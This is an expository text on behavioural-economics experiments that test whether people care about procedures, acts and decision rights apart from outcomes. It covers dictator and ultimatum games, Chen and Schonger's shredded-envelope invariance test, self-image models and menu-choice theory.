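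In a double-blind dictator game, even the experimenter cannot tell who gave what. Andreoni and Miller report that average gifts in two such experiments were 9 and 15 per cent of the total, compared with 23 per cent in their own study when the price of giving was 1. The experiments used different people and procedures, but the difference suggests that some dictators give because the experimenter is watching.

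*Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compares an ordinary double-blind game with one in which recipients did not know where the money came from or that they were part of an experiment. Gifts in the second game cannot be attempts to impress the recipient or to avoid disappointing someone who expects a share. They may still come from altruism, warm glow or a wish to think of oneself as generous.

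To test for self-image as a motive, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let dictators choose whether to find out how their decision would affect the other person. Suppose you can take $6 or $5, and don't know whether the $6 leaves the other person with $1 or with $5. You can find out for free by clicking a button. If you care enough about the other person to give up a dollar when it would help, you should click. Many participants didn't click, and fair choices were less common than when everyone knew the consequences.

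Some of the people who did not click may not have been curious. But other experimenters have found that many people who avoid such information before deciding look at it afterwards, and some even pay not to see it. This suggests that they wanted to take the money without thinking of themselves as selfish. It is harder to tell why people click and then share. They may care about the other person, or they may be unable to think well of themselves unless they look and then act fairly. Telling them that someone else had already helped the recipient would lead an altruist to give less, but it could also give someone concerned with her self-image an excuse to keep the money.

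## Testing for concern about procedures

In most experiments on giving, participants' choices change what somebody receives. To test whether people also care how an outcome comes about, an experimenter has to change the procedure while keeping the outcome the same. In the notation *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*), this means varying *r* while fixing the payoffs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and their probabilities. The experimenter also has to fix what people's behaviour signals about their intentions, because people react to kindness as well as to money. If participants still pay to have one procedure rather than another, a concern for outcomes and intentions cannot explain their choice.

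The employee's choice between having an impartial panel or a capricious manager decide her leave request was of this kind. Outside the laboratory, different procedures seldom lead to such similar outcomes. A fairer court usually reaches different verdicts, so someone who prefers it may do so only for the verdicts.

### Three concerns that people call procedural

Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, recall the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat for two children and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. If she would be equally happy for either child to have it, we can give each outcome a utility of 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as simply choosing a child, so expected-utility theory gives her no reason to prefer it. She may prefer it anyway because it gives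 the children equal chances. But we could predict this preference from the children's chances alone, so a mother with only this concern would be just as happy to draw straws.

People also react to the intentions behind an outcome. In one variant of the ultimatum game that Sugden and Wang describe, responders were more willing to accept a low offer generated by an unbiased random device than one chosen by the other player. Economists usually model this by comparing what a person did with what she could have done instead, so this concern, too, depends on outcomes, including some that never happened. For example, an offer of $2 is unkind if the proposer could have offered $5.

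Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, looked for a concern with the rules themselves, such as who may decide and who knows what. This concern need not depend on whether chances are equal or intentions are kind. In their example, people may refuse to recognise the winner of an election if they learn that some citizens had no chance to vote, even if the same candidate would have won anyway.

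### Paying for a procedure with the same outcome

To isolate this concern, Chlaß and colleagues had pairs of students at the University of Jena divide 200 units, worth €6. The proposer could offer 100 units each, or keep 20 and give the responder 180. Neither offer favoured the proposer, so responders had no greedy offers to resent. The study used three procedures, which differed in what the responder could do.

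| Procedure | What the responder can do | Responder's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Agree or disagree, with no effect on the payoffs | 1 |
| Yes-no game | Accept or reject without seeing the offer | 2 |
| Ultimatum game | Accept or reject after seeing the offer | 4 |

A rejection in the yes-no or ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing. The proposer has two strategies in every game. The responder has four strategies in the ultimatum game because she can accept or reject each of the two offers.

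Of the 352 students, 186 faced the yes-no and ultimatum games and 166 faced the dictator and ultimatum games. They chose their moves for both roles in both games before learning which role they had. Each game then had a 50 per cent chance of counting, but students could offer 5 units, or 15 cents, to guarantee that their preferred game counted. A lottery picked one member of each pair, and only that person's offer took effect. Since paying 5 units raised the chance of the preferred game from 50 to 100 per cent, a student should have paid only if she valued it at least 10 units more than the other.

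Chlaß and colleagues also asked students to guess how many of four randomly drawn players in the other role had made each choice, and paid €3 for a correct answer. This let them identify 140 students who appeared to expect the same outcome from both games. The proposers in this group always offered the equal split and expected all four responders to accept any offer. The responders accepted everything and expected all four proposers to offer the equal split. If these students were certain of their guesses, standard models of self-interest, inequality aversion and reciprocity predict that they would be indifferent between the games.

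| Games | Preferred game | Stated this preference | Were willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum (60 students) | Dictator | 35 (58%) | 15 (25%) |
| | Ultimatum | 4 (7%) | 2 (3%) |
| Yes-no and ultimatum (80 students) | Yes-no | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) |
| | Ultimatum | 17 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

Fifty-nine per cent stated a preference, and 21 per cent were willing to pay 10 units for it. Paying is better evidence of concern, because stating a preference cost nothing. Those who did not pay may still have cared, but they valued their preference at less than 10 units.

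Chlaß and colleagues suggest that people dislike unequal decision rights much as they dislike unequal incomes. If *n*₁ is the number of strategies a player has and *n*₂ the number the other player has, her utility falls by

α max(*n*₂ − *n*₁, 0) + β max(*n*₁ − *n*₂, 0), with α ≥ β.

In the yes-no game, both players have two strategies, so neither loses anything. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has two fewer strategies than the responder, so the proposer loses 2α and the responder loses 2β. Proposers should therefore want the yes-no game more than responders do, and 18 of 42 proposers did prefer it, compared with 9 of 38 responders.

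### Simplicity, efficiency and doubtful beliefs

Half of the 30 students who were willing to pay chose the dictator game, in which the responder has no say. Many of those who preferred it explained that it ruled out both players getting nothing. Chlaß and colleagues call this a concern for efficiency and count it as procedural because these students did not expect anyone to reject an offer, though some of them may not have been sure that no one would.

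A student who thinks that each responder has an 85 per cent chance of accepting should still guess that all four responders will accept, because that is the most likely outcome. A selfish proposer with this belief expects 85 units from offering an equal split in the ultimatum game and 100 in the dictator game. Raising her chance of playing the dictator game by 50 percentage points is worth 7.5 units to her, so she should pay the 5 units. The beliefs that Chlaß and colleagues collected are too coarse to rule out this selfish motive for the ten proposers who paid for the dictator game. It cannot explain why five responders also paid, because they decided for themselves whether to reject and had already chosen to accept every offer.

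Imprecise beliefs are less likely to explain why proposers chose the yes-no game. Proposers were, if anything, slightly more confident that responders would accept in the ultimatum game, so self-interest should have led them to prefer it. But this compares group averages, so the 11 students who paid for the yes-no game could have been exceptions.

The yes-no game is also easier to understand. Responders who rated it one point simpler on a seven-point scale were about 9 percentage points more likely to prefer it. Simplicity ratings did not predict proposers' preferences.

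To find out whether the choices had an ethical motive, Chlaß and colleagues gave the students a test by the psychologist Georg Lind. It presents two moral dilemmas and asks people how far they agree with 24 arguments about them. The arguments represent the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six types of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to following one's conscience. One type appeals to the equal rights people have under a social contract. Proposers who scored one standard deviation higher on this type were about 22 percentage points more likely to prefer the yes-no game. A preference for the dictator game was not related to any of the six types.

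This is some evidence that the preferences for the yes-no game were not random, but the pattern is inconsistent. Among the 21 responders with complete data, those who reasoned more in terms of equal rights were slightly less likely to prefer the yes-no game. The relationship became positive only when Chlaß and colleagues left out the responders who preferred the ultimatum game, which reduced the sample to 15. Reasoning about equal rights also predicted a preference for the ultimatum game over indifference. The yes-no game gives both players equal rights and the ultimatum game lets the responder know what she is agreeing to, so this reasoning could lead to either preference. We therefore cannot use it to identify which feature of the games people valued. Chlaß and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

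Matching outcomes also makes the sample less representative. *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions* (Chlaß, 2026) reports that the 47 per cent of students who relied most on equal-rights reasoning all played differently in the two games or expected others to, so none of them could be in the matched group. People who care a lot about rules may play differently to compensate for unfair ones, which excludes them from the test. The experiment can therefore provide evidence that some people care about procedures, but the 21 per cent is not an estimate of how many do.

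In an experiment reported in *Pricing Procedural Fairness*, Tontrup and Dittrich found that people in a hierarchy preferred a transparent mechanism to an opaque one even though the extra information did not affect their payoffs. In Dold and Khadjavi's experiment, *Jumping the Queue*, two of three players could bargain over a place in a queue, and the third could punish them for it. A simple model of procedural preferences explained some participants' behaviour.

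### Unequal opportunities and unequal chances

Sugden and Wang studied how people react to unequal rules when the resulting inequality is the same. They say that a two-player game gives equal opportunity if the players' positions are interchangeable, meaning that the strategies can be numbered so that either player would always get the same payoff from playing *k* against the other's *l*. The loser of such a game cannot complain about the rules, because she could have made the winner's choice and the winner could have made hers.

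In the experiment, 254 people played a card game in pairs. Each player received a card numbered from 1 to 100 and could replace it, and the higher card won the round. Under the fair rules, both players had up to three replacements. Under the unfair rules, one player had up to three and the other had one. The first player to win four rounds received nine lottery tickets and the other received three. Another 72 people competed for the same tickets by encoding words.

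The players could then take tickets from each other in turn. For every three tickets a player took, she kept one and the other two were lost. The more acceptable people found the original division, the less they should have taken.

| How the nine-to-three division came about | Pairs that left it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Fair card game | 44.2% |
| Unfair card game, won by the player with more replacements | 22.4% |
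| Encoding words | 38.9% |

The difference between the two card games was statistically significant. Both losers and winners took more after unfair rules. Sugden and Wang had expected this of losers, but they had expected winners to take less, because winners would see that the losers had a grievance. Unfair rules therefore led to more conflict, but resentment among the losers cannot be the whole explanation.

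The experiment did not keep the players' expected outcomes equal. With good play, the player with three replacements had a 77 per cent chance of winning under the unfair rules. She could expect 0.77 × 9 + 0.23 × 3 = 7.6 tickets, while her opponent could expect only 4.4. As Chlaß points out, people may have objected to these unequal chances, as Machina's mother would, rather than to the unequal number of replacements. One could test this by using a lottery with odds of 77 to 23 to pick the winner. If people then took as many tickets as they did after the unfair card game, unequal chances would be enough to explain the result.

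Chlaß also objects that the ticket-taking game usually gives more options to the loser of the card game, so it is not a neutral way to measure people's reactions. But losers of the fair card game usually got more options too, so this alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

### Compensating people for having fewer rights

Chlaß's own experiment tested whether some people use money to make up for unequal rules. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer learned an item's quality *v*, a number between 0 and 10, and offered a price. The seller did not know the quality and could only accept or reject the offer. The item was worth *v* to the buyer and *qv* to the seller, where *q* was 0.2 or 0.6. The buyer thus had more information and many more options than the seller.

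Suppose every quality is equally likely and *q* is 0.6. A seller who receives an offer of *p* can infer that the item is worth at least *p* to the buyer, so its average quality is (10 + *p*)/2. She breaks even if *p* = 0.6 × (10 + *p*)/2, which gives a price of about 4.29. A selfish buyer who values the item at 9 would offer only that much. If he offers 6 instead, he may want to compensate the seller for having fewer rights, but he may also want to share his profit, or he may fear that she will reject a lower price.

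Chlaß again used the moral-judgement test to distinguish these motives. Among the 286 students, buyers who relied more on equal-rights reasoning were more likely to make offers far above the selfish price. Sellers who relied on it were less likely to accept some of the lowest offers, especially when most items were of high quality and the buyer could have afforded to pay more. The results for sellers varied with the size of the offer, and in one group neither of the two measures of moral reasoning had a clear effect.

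In this experiment, the evidence for a procedural concern comes entirely from the moral-judgement test. Chlaß treats the test score as an instrument, which requires that it affect offers only through a concern for equal rights. But someone who believes in equal rights may also believe in equal incomes, and would then offer more even if the seller had as many rights as the buyer. The auction therefore cannot separate the two concerns the way a choice between procedures with identical outcomes could.

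### Writing the procedure into the outcome

One could accept all these results and still deny that people care about procedures separately from outcomes. Perhaps the students who paid for the yes-no game wanted a different outcome, "100 units each, with equal rights" instead of "100 units each, with unequal rights". Similarly, Machina's mother may think it better for Mary to get the treat by a fair toss than by being picked. If so, these are two different outcomes, and her choices fit expected-utility theory again.

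Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, use examples from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to discuss the problem. A guest who can choose between a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one. When only the small and medium pieces are left, she takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces can explain both choices, but she may think it rude to take the largest piece available. If we describe the pieces as "largest" and "second-largest" among those available, instead of as small, medium and large, her choices are consistent because she takes the second-largest both times.

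Sen called preferences menu-dependent when what an option means to a person depends on what else is available. He also described chooser dependence, in which it matters who makes the choice. A guest may be delighted if her host gives her the most comfortable chair but refuse to take it herself.

These descriptions explain the guests' behaviour, but redescribing options in a similar way could make any behaviour look consistent. If we include the whole menu in the description of each option, the medium piece from a set of three and the medium piece from a set of two are different options. No option then appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict, and even a guest who chose at random would pass the test. Howard Raiffa made a similar complaint about attempts to explain away the Allais paradox by giving different names to the same payoff: "no longer is zero the same as zero". An analyst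 who infers rewards from behaviour faces the same problem in deciding what counts as a state. If the state includes everything that has happened, each situation can have its own reward, and nothing learned in one situation applies to another.

### Restrictions that make the claim testable

Philosophers have proposed rules for when to treat two outcomes as different. John Broome says we should do this only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Under a rule that Baccelli and Mongin trace to James Dreier, the person must actually prefer one of them. Baccelli and Mongin object to Broome's rule because politeness might justify the guest's choice without being her reason for it. Dreier's rule avoids this problem, but to apply it we need to know what she actually prefers. We could ask the guest about the cake, but people facing more complicated choices may not recognise the distinctions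 that a theorist draws.

Baccelli and Mongin instead recommend turning the new description into a full theory and checking its implications. Some explanations fail this check. A popular explanation of the Allais choices is that getting nothing would cause more regret in the first case, where the person could have had $2,400 for certain, than in the second, where both options were gambles.

Suppose that a draw from 100 tickets decides both cases, and that regret depends on what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. In both cases, the person compares $2,500 with $2,400 on tickets 1 to 33, and nothing with $2,400 on ticket 34. On the remaining tickets, both options pay $2,400 in the first case and nothing in the second, so neither gives cause for regret. This kind of regret therefore cannot explain why people choose differently in the two cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz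 suggests keeping the expected-utility rule and restricting the utility function. That would also rule out some patterns of choice, provided that the restrictions do not change to fit each new observation.

The restriction could be that the guest never takes the largest piece and otherwise follows a fixed ranking. If we add an extra-large piece to the first three and she takes the small one, this theory is wrong, because the medium piece is still available and she chose it over the small one when there were only three. A description that changed with every menu could not be refuted this way, because it would fit any choice she made.

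Another of Sen's examples shows why we also need to control for information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She may have learned something about her host from the new option. If she had already known about the cocaine, adding it to the menu should not change her choice. But the polite guest would avoid the largest piece however much she knew about her host.

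We can restrict the claim about procedures in the same way, by counting only money as the outcome and assuming the procedure matters only through the number of strategies each player has. Then, if people dislike having either more or fewer rights than others, nobody should prefer the ultimatum game to the yes-no game. But 17 of the 80 students did, although only two were willing to pay for it. They may have wanted responders to see the offer before answering or, if they were responders themselves, wanted more control over the decision.

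Chlaß and Gerhard Riener later ran an experiment to separate decision rights from information. Students could change either one for an opponent without changing the payoffs in the game. According to Chlaß, they were willing to give up money only when the opponent's decision rights were at stake. This is evidence against a taste for equal information as a general explanation of procedural choices. That explanation would have been impossible to test if each procedure had simply counted as a different outcome.

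## Testing whether acts matter apart from their consequences

The traveller may refuse a cheaper ticket because buying it would break a promise to her usual travel agent. But breaking the promise would also cost the agent a commission, so her refusal does not show whether she minds breaking the promise or the agent's loss. To find out whether people care about the act itself, the *d* in *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*), an experimenter must let them act without the usual consequences.

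Chen and Schonger test this by making it uncertain whether a decision will take effect. In their version of the dictator game, the giver's choice takes effect with probability *p*. Otherwise the recipient gets a fixed amount whatever the giver chose, and nobody else ever learns what she decided. She knows *p* in advance, and they look at whether her gift changes with *p*.

### Why concern for consequences keeps the gift constant

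When a gift is less likely to take effect, its expected cost to the giver is lower, but so is the good it can be expected to do. Chen and Schonger's invariance theorem shows that these two changes cancel out for someone who cares only about consequences, so the gift that is best for her at one probability is best at every other probability above zero.

The proof is short if she maximises expected utility. Suppose she has 10 to divide and gives *d*, and the recipient gets *k* if her choice does not take effect. Her expected utility is

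*p* · *u*(10 − *d*, *d*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(10 − *k*, *k*).

The second term does not contain *d*, so her choice cannot affect it. The first term is *u*(10 − *d*, *d*) times a positive number, and the gift that makes it largest is the same whatever that number is. This holds whether she is selfish, altruistic or averse to inequality. It also holds if she cares what the recipient thinks of her, because the recipient learns of her decision only if it takes effect.

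This proof would be of limited use alone, because many people violate expected utility, as the Allais choices show. If their gifts changed with *p*, we could not tell whether expected utility had failed or the assumption that only consequences matter. Chen and Schonger therefore rely on a weaker condition, first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give her something she likes at least as much as that outcome. Her own ranking determines which outcomes are better, so the condition allows for envy and a taste for fairness. Cumulative prospect theory and some other theories that accommodate the Allais choices also satisfy it.

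Suppose she gives 1 instead of 4 when her choice has a 50 per cent chance of taking effect. She must then like the result of giving 1 at least as much as the result of giving 4, because otherwise giving 4 would have offered her a 50 per cent chance of something better and the same outcome the rest of the time. Giving 1 is therefore at least as good as giving 4 at every other probability too, so she has no reason to switch.

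The argument requires her never to choose a strictly dominated lottery and never to prefer a lottery to one that weakly dominates it. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, explain why the first requirement is not enough. Someone may be indifferent between two outcomes but prefer lotteries that give them more equal chances, like Machina's mother with her treat. She meets the first requirement because no lottery between two equally good outcomes strictly dominates another, yet her choices can change with the probability.

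### An example with a sense of duty

Now suppose a person values her own money and also feels a duty to give, so that her utility is *x*₁ + 2√*d*. The duty term depends on what she decides, whether or not it takes effect. With an endowment of 10, she maximises

*p*(10 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(10 − *k*) + 2√*d*.

Giving slightly more costs her *p* per unit on average and adds 1/√*d* per unit to the duty term. She gives the amount at which these are equal, *d* = 1/*p*². That is 1 if her choice is certain to take effect and 4 if it takes effect half the time.

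We can compare her with two other people. One cares only about consequences and has the utility *x*₁ + 2√*x*₂, where *x*₂ is what the recipient gets. The other believes she must give exactly 1 and lets nothing override this duty.

| Chance that the choice takes effect | Gift if she cares only about consequences | Gift if she follows only duty | Gift if she weighs money against duty |
|---|---|---|---|
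| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In an ordinary dictator game, where every choice takes effect, observed choices cannot distinguish between people who care only about consequences, people who follow only duty, and people who weigh money against duty. Lowering the probability that a choice takes effect reveals the people with mixed motives, but it still cannot separate the other two groups.

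This is an awkward limit, because the best-known example of a duty motive is a pure one. Immanuel Kant held that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. He thought this duty did not depend on whether the friend had already slipped out. A person who lived by this rule would behave the same way at every probability, so the test would not detect her sense of duty. The test can also miss mixed motives. If duty and consequences recommend the same amount, a person's gift will stay the same, so a constant gift is not evidence that duty is absent.

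When a gift changes with *p*, the direction can show whether the person's sense of duty favours a larger or smaller gift than concern for consequences does. In Chen and Schonger's 2013 working paper, a person has one ideal gift when she thinks of consequences and another when she thinks of duty, and her utility falls with the square of the distance from each. Her actual gift is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on duty grows as *p* falls. Suppose her ideal gift is 2 when she thinks of consequences and 8 when she thinks of duty, and she gives the two equal importance. She gives 5 if her choice is certain to take effect and 6 if it takes effect half the time. For someone with the two ideals reversed, perhaps because she feels a stronger duty to her own family, the gift falls from 5 to 4. A group with equal numbers of both would always give 5 on average, so the average would not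 reveal the duty motive. The direction is also harder to interpret if the value a person places on doing her duty depends on how much money she has left.

### Shredded envelopes and online bonuses

Chen and Schonger carried out the test in a laboratory in Zurich. Participants aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders (one session used 10 francs). They first watched a demonstration of a paper shredder and a wheel with 16 numbers. The experimenters opened the shredder's bin to show that it destroyed documents. Each participant then marked an amount on a form and sealed it in an envelope. For some, the choice had a 15 in 16 chance of taking effect, and for others a 3 in 16 chance. After spinning the wheel, the experimenters shredded the envelopes that did not count without opening them.

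Participants gave 25 per cent of the money on average when their choice was likely to count and 38 per cent when it was unlikely to. Only 71 of the 264 participants provided data, because the experimenters shredded the other envelopes unopened, which kept those choices private. The estimated effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, although a test comparing medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

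The online study was larger and had a wider range of probabilities. Chen and Schonger asked 902 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to split a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. Depending on the group, a worker's choice had a 100, 67, 33, 5 or 1 per cent chance of taking effect. The average gift was 18 per cent of the bonus when the choice always counted and 27 per cent when it counted 1 per cent of the time. Using all five groups, Chen and Schonger estimated that gifts would be about 7 percentage points higher when a choice never counts than when it always does. This is about a third of the average gift, which is why they say people became 33 per cent more charitable. The effect was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the probability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in gifts.

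In both studies, each participant saw only one probability, so they could not compare two versions and guess that they should give more in one. The results are evidence that some participants had mixed motives, but we cannot tell which ones because we saw each person's choice at only one probability.

### Other reasons why gifts might change

A person with no sense of duty might want the charity to receive a certain amount on average. Suppose she has 10 to divide, her target is 6, and the charity gets nothing when her choice does not count. She gives 6 when her choice is certain to count and 7.5 when it has an 80 per cent chance of counting, since 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. A sense of duty might produce the same rise. Like the mother in Machina's example, she cares about chances as well as outcomes, which violates dominance.

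To rule out this explanation, Chen and Schonger varied what the charity received when a participant's choice did not count. For some participants it received nothing, and for others it received the whole endowment. If it received the whole endowment, the person with a target of 6 would give less as her choice became less likely to count. With an 80 per cent chance that her choice counted, the charity could already expect 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she would give only 5, which adds the remaining 0.8 × 5 = 4. In the laboratory, average gifts rose in both groups as choices became less likely to count.

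| What the charity gets if the choice does not count | Average gift with a 15 in 16 chance of counting | Average gift with a 3 in 16 chance of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| The whole endowment | 20% | 34% |

Each of these averages comes from a small number of envelopes. The online study also found increases of 6 to 7 points in both cases, though neither was statistically significant by itself. Some participants may have had a target, but targets alone would have moved gifts in opposite directions.

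Another possibility is that people put little thought into a choice that will probably not count. Thinking takes the same effort whether or not the choice takes effect, so when *p* is low they may use a simple rule, such as giving half. If so, they should decide faster when their choice is unlikely to count. In the laboratory, participants took about the same time at both probabilities. Online, where Chen and Schonger could measure only the length of the whole session, people spent less time when their choice was certain to count, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, but neither study gives evidence that people made less effort when their choice was unlikely to count.

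Participants may also have wanted to impress the experimenter. The shredder prevented this in the laboratory for choices that did not count, but online the experimenters could see every choice. Chen and Schonger suggest that a strong wish to impress might make gifts vary less with the probability that a choice counts. But a moderate wish could produce the same pattern as duty. If the term 2√*d* in the earlier example stood for the experimenter's good opinion, the person would still give 1 when her choice was certain to count and 4 when it counted half the time. The online study is therefore weaker evidence of duty than the shredding experiment, despite its larger sample.

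### Whether self-image is a consequence

Someone who gives partly to think well of herself gets that benefit even if her envelope is shredded and the gift never takes effect, because she remembers what she wrote. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (2024), Bénabou, Falk and colleagues model a person who knows how much she cares when she chooses but later remembers only what she did, and judges herself by it. She cares about the good she does, what it costs her and what her choice implies about her character. If her choice takes effect with probability *p*, the expected good and cost are multiplied by *p*, while the benefit to her image stays the same. This is equivalent to dividing the weight on her image by *p*, so if one choice in ten takes effect, her image matters ten times as much relative to the good and the cost.

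Bénabou and colleagues treat such people as consequentialists. If self-image is a consequence, then a decision has consequences even after the experimenter has shredded it, and the invariance theorem does not apply. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty because economists usually model self-image as ego, comparison with others or investment in one's future behaviour, none of which Kant had in mind. The conceptual distinction is reasonable, but their experiment does not separate the two motives. To do that, an experimenter would have to change what people later remember or learn about themselves without changing the act. The shredding results suggest that people still care about something when nobody else can find out what they chose, which could be duty, self-image or both.

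Concern for self-image does not always make people more generous when their choices are unlikely to count. A low probability lets them feel generous at little expected cost, but it can also give them an excuse to be less generous. *Actions and the Self* reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it, with varying chances that the decision would take effect. About twice as many people seemed to use the circumstances as an excuse as seemed to act generously in order to see themselves as generous.

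Bénabou and colleagues also show that refusing to do something at any price is weaker evidence of duty than it looks. They offered 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation for treating tuberculosis, enough to save one life on average. Some chose between the donation and €100. Others made 21 choices, with amounts from €0 to €200, and knew that at most one would count. Because each amount is equally likely to be drawn, someone who turns down all of them gives up only €100 on average. A consequentialist who wants to look good may find this worth paying to appear unwilling to trade a life for any amount of money.

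When choices were anonymous, 59 per cent of those offered the single choice turned down €100 to save a life, compared with 48 per cent of those with the list. When a committee would see the choices, the share was instead higher with the list, at 72 per cent compared with 63 per cent for the single choice. Neither difference quite reached the 5 per cent significance level, but there was much stronger evidence that being observed had a larger effect with the list. For a university gift voucher, which has little to do with morality, the two methods gave similar results.

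### Generosity when choices rarely count

Experimenters often ask people for many decisions and carry out one at random, as Andreoni and Miller did. This saves money, and it is harmless if people care only about consequences and respect dominance. If they also care about the act itself, it can exaggerate their generosity. Someone with the duty term 2√*d* who makes two such decisions, one of which will be carried out, gives 4 in each, instead of the 1 they would give in a single decision that was certain to be carried out. Chen and Schonger point out that surveys have the same problem, because a hypothetical answer has little chance of affecting anything. They also argue that higher stakes would not remove the bias.

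Experiments comparing ways of paying people have had mixed results. Chisadza, Nicholls and Yitbarek (2023), in *The role of incentive structure in eliciting willingness to donate*, asked 1,028 South Africans to divide money between themselves and a charity. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked people in Britain to divide £1 or £5 with a stranger.

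| Average share given | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, South Africa | 41% | 48% | 50% |
| Stranger, £1 | About 42% | About 42% | About 42% |
| Stranger, £5 | 31% | 42% | 41% |

When Chisadza and colleagues paid one person in ten but made the stakes five times as large, the average gift was 51 per cent, so higher stakes did not reduce generosity. *Shall we pay all?* (Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez, 2018) found that paying one person in ten gave much the same results as paying everyone, while hypothetical choices produced far fewer selfish players. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that a 2023 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments with students also found similar behaviour under the two payment schemes.

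Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that people respond to the expected value of the money, and that a one in ten chance of £5 is worth too little to affect them. But the invariance theorem implies that someone who cares only about consequences should divide £5 the same way whether or not the payment is certain. An explanation based on expected value therefore has to include another factor, such as the effort of thinking, a concern for image or a sense of duty, and these experiments were not designed to identify which. People may also misjudge the probability. Participants whom Brañas-Garza and colleagues told that payments were hypothetical still put the chance of real money at 30 per cent on average.

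The bias may differ between groups, so analysts cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone's gifts. In the South African experiment, men and women both gave 41 per cent when everyone was paid, but with hypothetical money men gave 56 per cent and women 46 per cent. A survey would have suggested that men were more generous.

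## Testing for the value of deciding for oneself

The traveller may turn down the assistant's offer because she wants to choose her own tickets. Her utility *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*) then depends on *h*, who holds the decision, and the amount *k* she would give up to keep the decision is the intrinsic value of the decision right. But people have other good reasons to keep a decision. They may expect to choose better than an agent would. Even if they expect the agent to do as well on average, they may dislike not knowing what it will do. Suppose one assistant always saves the traveller €20, and another saves her €60 half the time and costs her €20 the other half. Both save €20 on average, but a cautious person might accept the first and refuse the second, even if she didn't mind who decided.

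People may also delegate for practical reasons. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of people who let a financial adviser invest their money despite fees they would rather not pay, because they gain more from the adviser's skill than they lose from the conflict of interest. Whether someone delegates therefore doesn't by itself show whether they value control.

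### Menus, flexibility and temptation

Economists have found the same ambiguity in choices between menus, where a person first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. Keeping a decision is like keeping the whole menu, while handing it to an agent leaves a person with whatever the agent picks.

Suppose the traveller can buy a ticket for the 9 o'clock train or pay more for one that is also valid at 11. She may like having a choice, or she may not know yet which train will suit her. David Kreps modelled the second explanation in 1979. The person imagines several possible future tastes, expects to pick the best option under whichever taste she turns out to have, and adds up the results:

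*V*(*A*) = Σ max *U*(*x*, *s*).

Here *A* is the menu, the sum runs over the possible tastes *s*, and the maximum is over the options *x* in *A*. Kreps proved that a ranking of menus fits this formula exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either.

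Someone who values freedom for its own sake can meet both conditions. Suppose there is also a night bus at 3 a.m. and she values a ticket by the number of departures it lets her choose from, so that tickets for one, two and three departures are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her. Another person cares only about the journey. She thinks that exactly one of the three departures, each equally likely, will suit her, and that catching it will be worth 3. On average, tickets for one, two and three departures are also worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, so the two people would pay the same for every ticket.

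People's later choices might help distinguish valuing the freedom to decide from being uncertain about future tastes. If someone buys a flexible train ticket for years and always takes the 9 o'clock train, uncertainty about her tastes becomes a weaker explanation. But she may still have bought the flexible ticket in case of an emergency, even though none occurred.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the model in 2001 to menus of lotteries. Under their assumptions, a person's choices between these menus identify which tastes she thinks she might have in the future. The choices don't identify how likely she thinks each taste is, because only probability times utility affects them, as with Ada's and Bea's insurance.

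People sometimes prefer a smaller menu, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained in 2001 by temptation. In their model, a menu is worth

*W*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *u* measures how good an option seems when she picks the menu, *v* measures how tempting it will be later, and both maxima are over the options on the menu. Suppose the traveller wants to arrive sober. Tea has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, and beer has a *u* of 2 and a *v* of 2. A carriage that sells only tea is worth 5 to her. In a carriage that sells both, she still drinks tea, because 5 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the beer costs her 2, so the carriage is worth only 3. She would pay to sit where nobody sells beer, although she wouldn't have drunk any.

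She might make the same choice because she finds deciding tiring. We could separate the two explanations by adding coffee, which doesn't tempt her, to the menu with only tea. She should like this menu less than tea alone if she finds deciding tiring, but at least as much if she only wants to avoid temptation. If she values having options but fears the beer, the two motives may cancel out and leave her indifferent between the carriages, so her choice wouldn't show that she values having options.

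### A rule that finds the point of indifference

To measure *k*, an experimenter must find a case where a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and giving it up, then measure how much she values the two sets of consequences when no decision right is involved. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment that does both.

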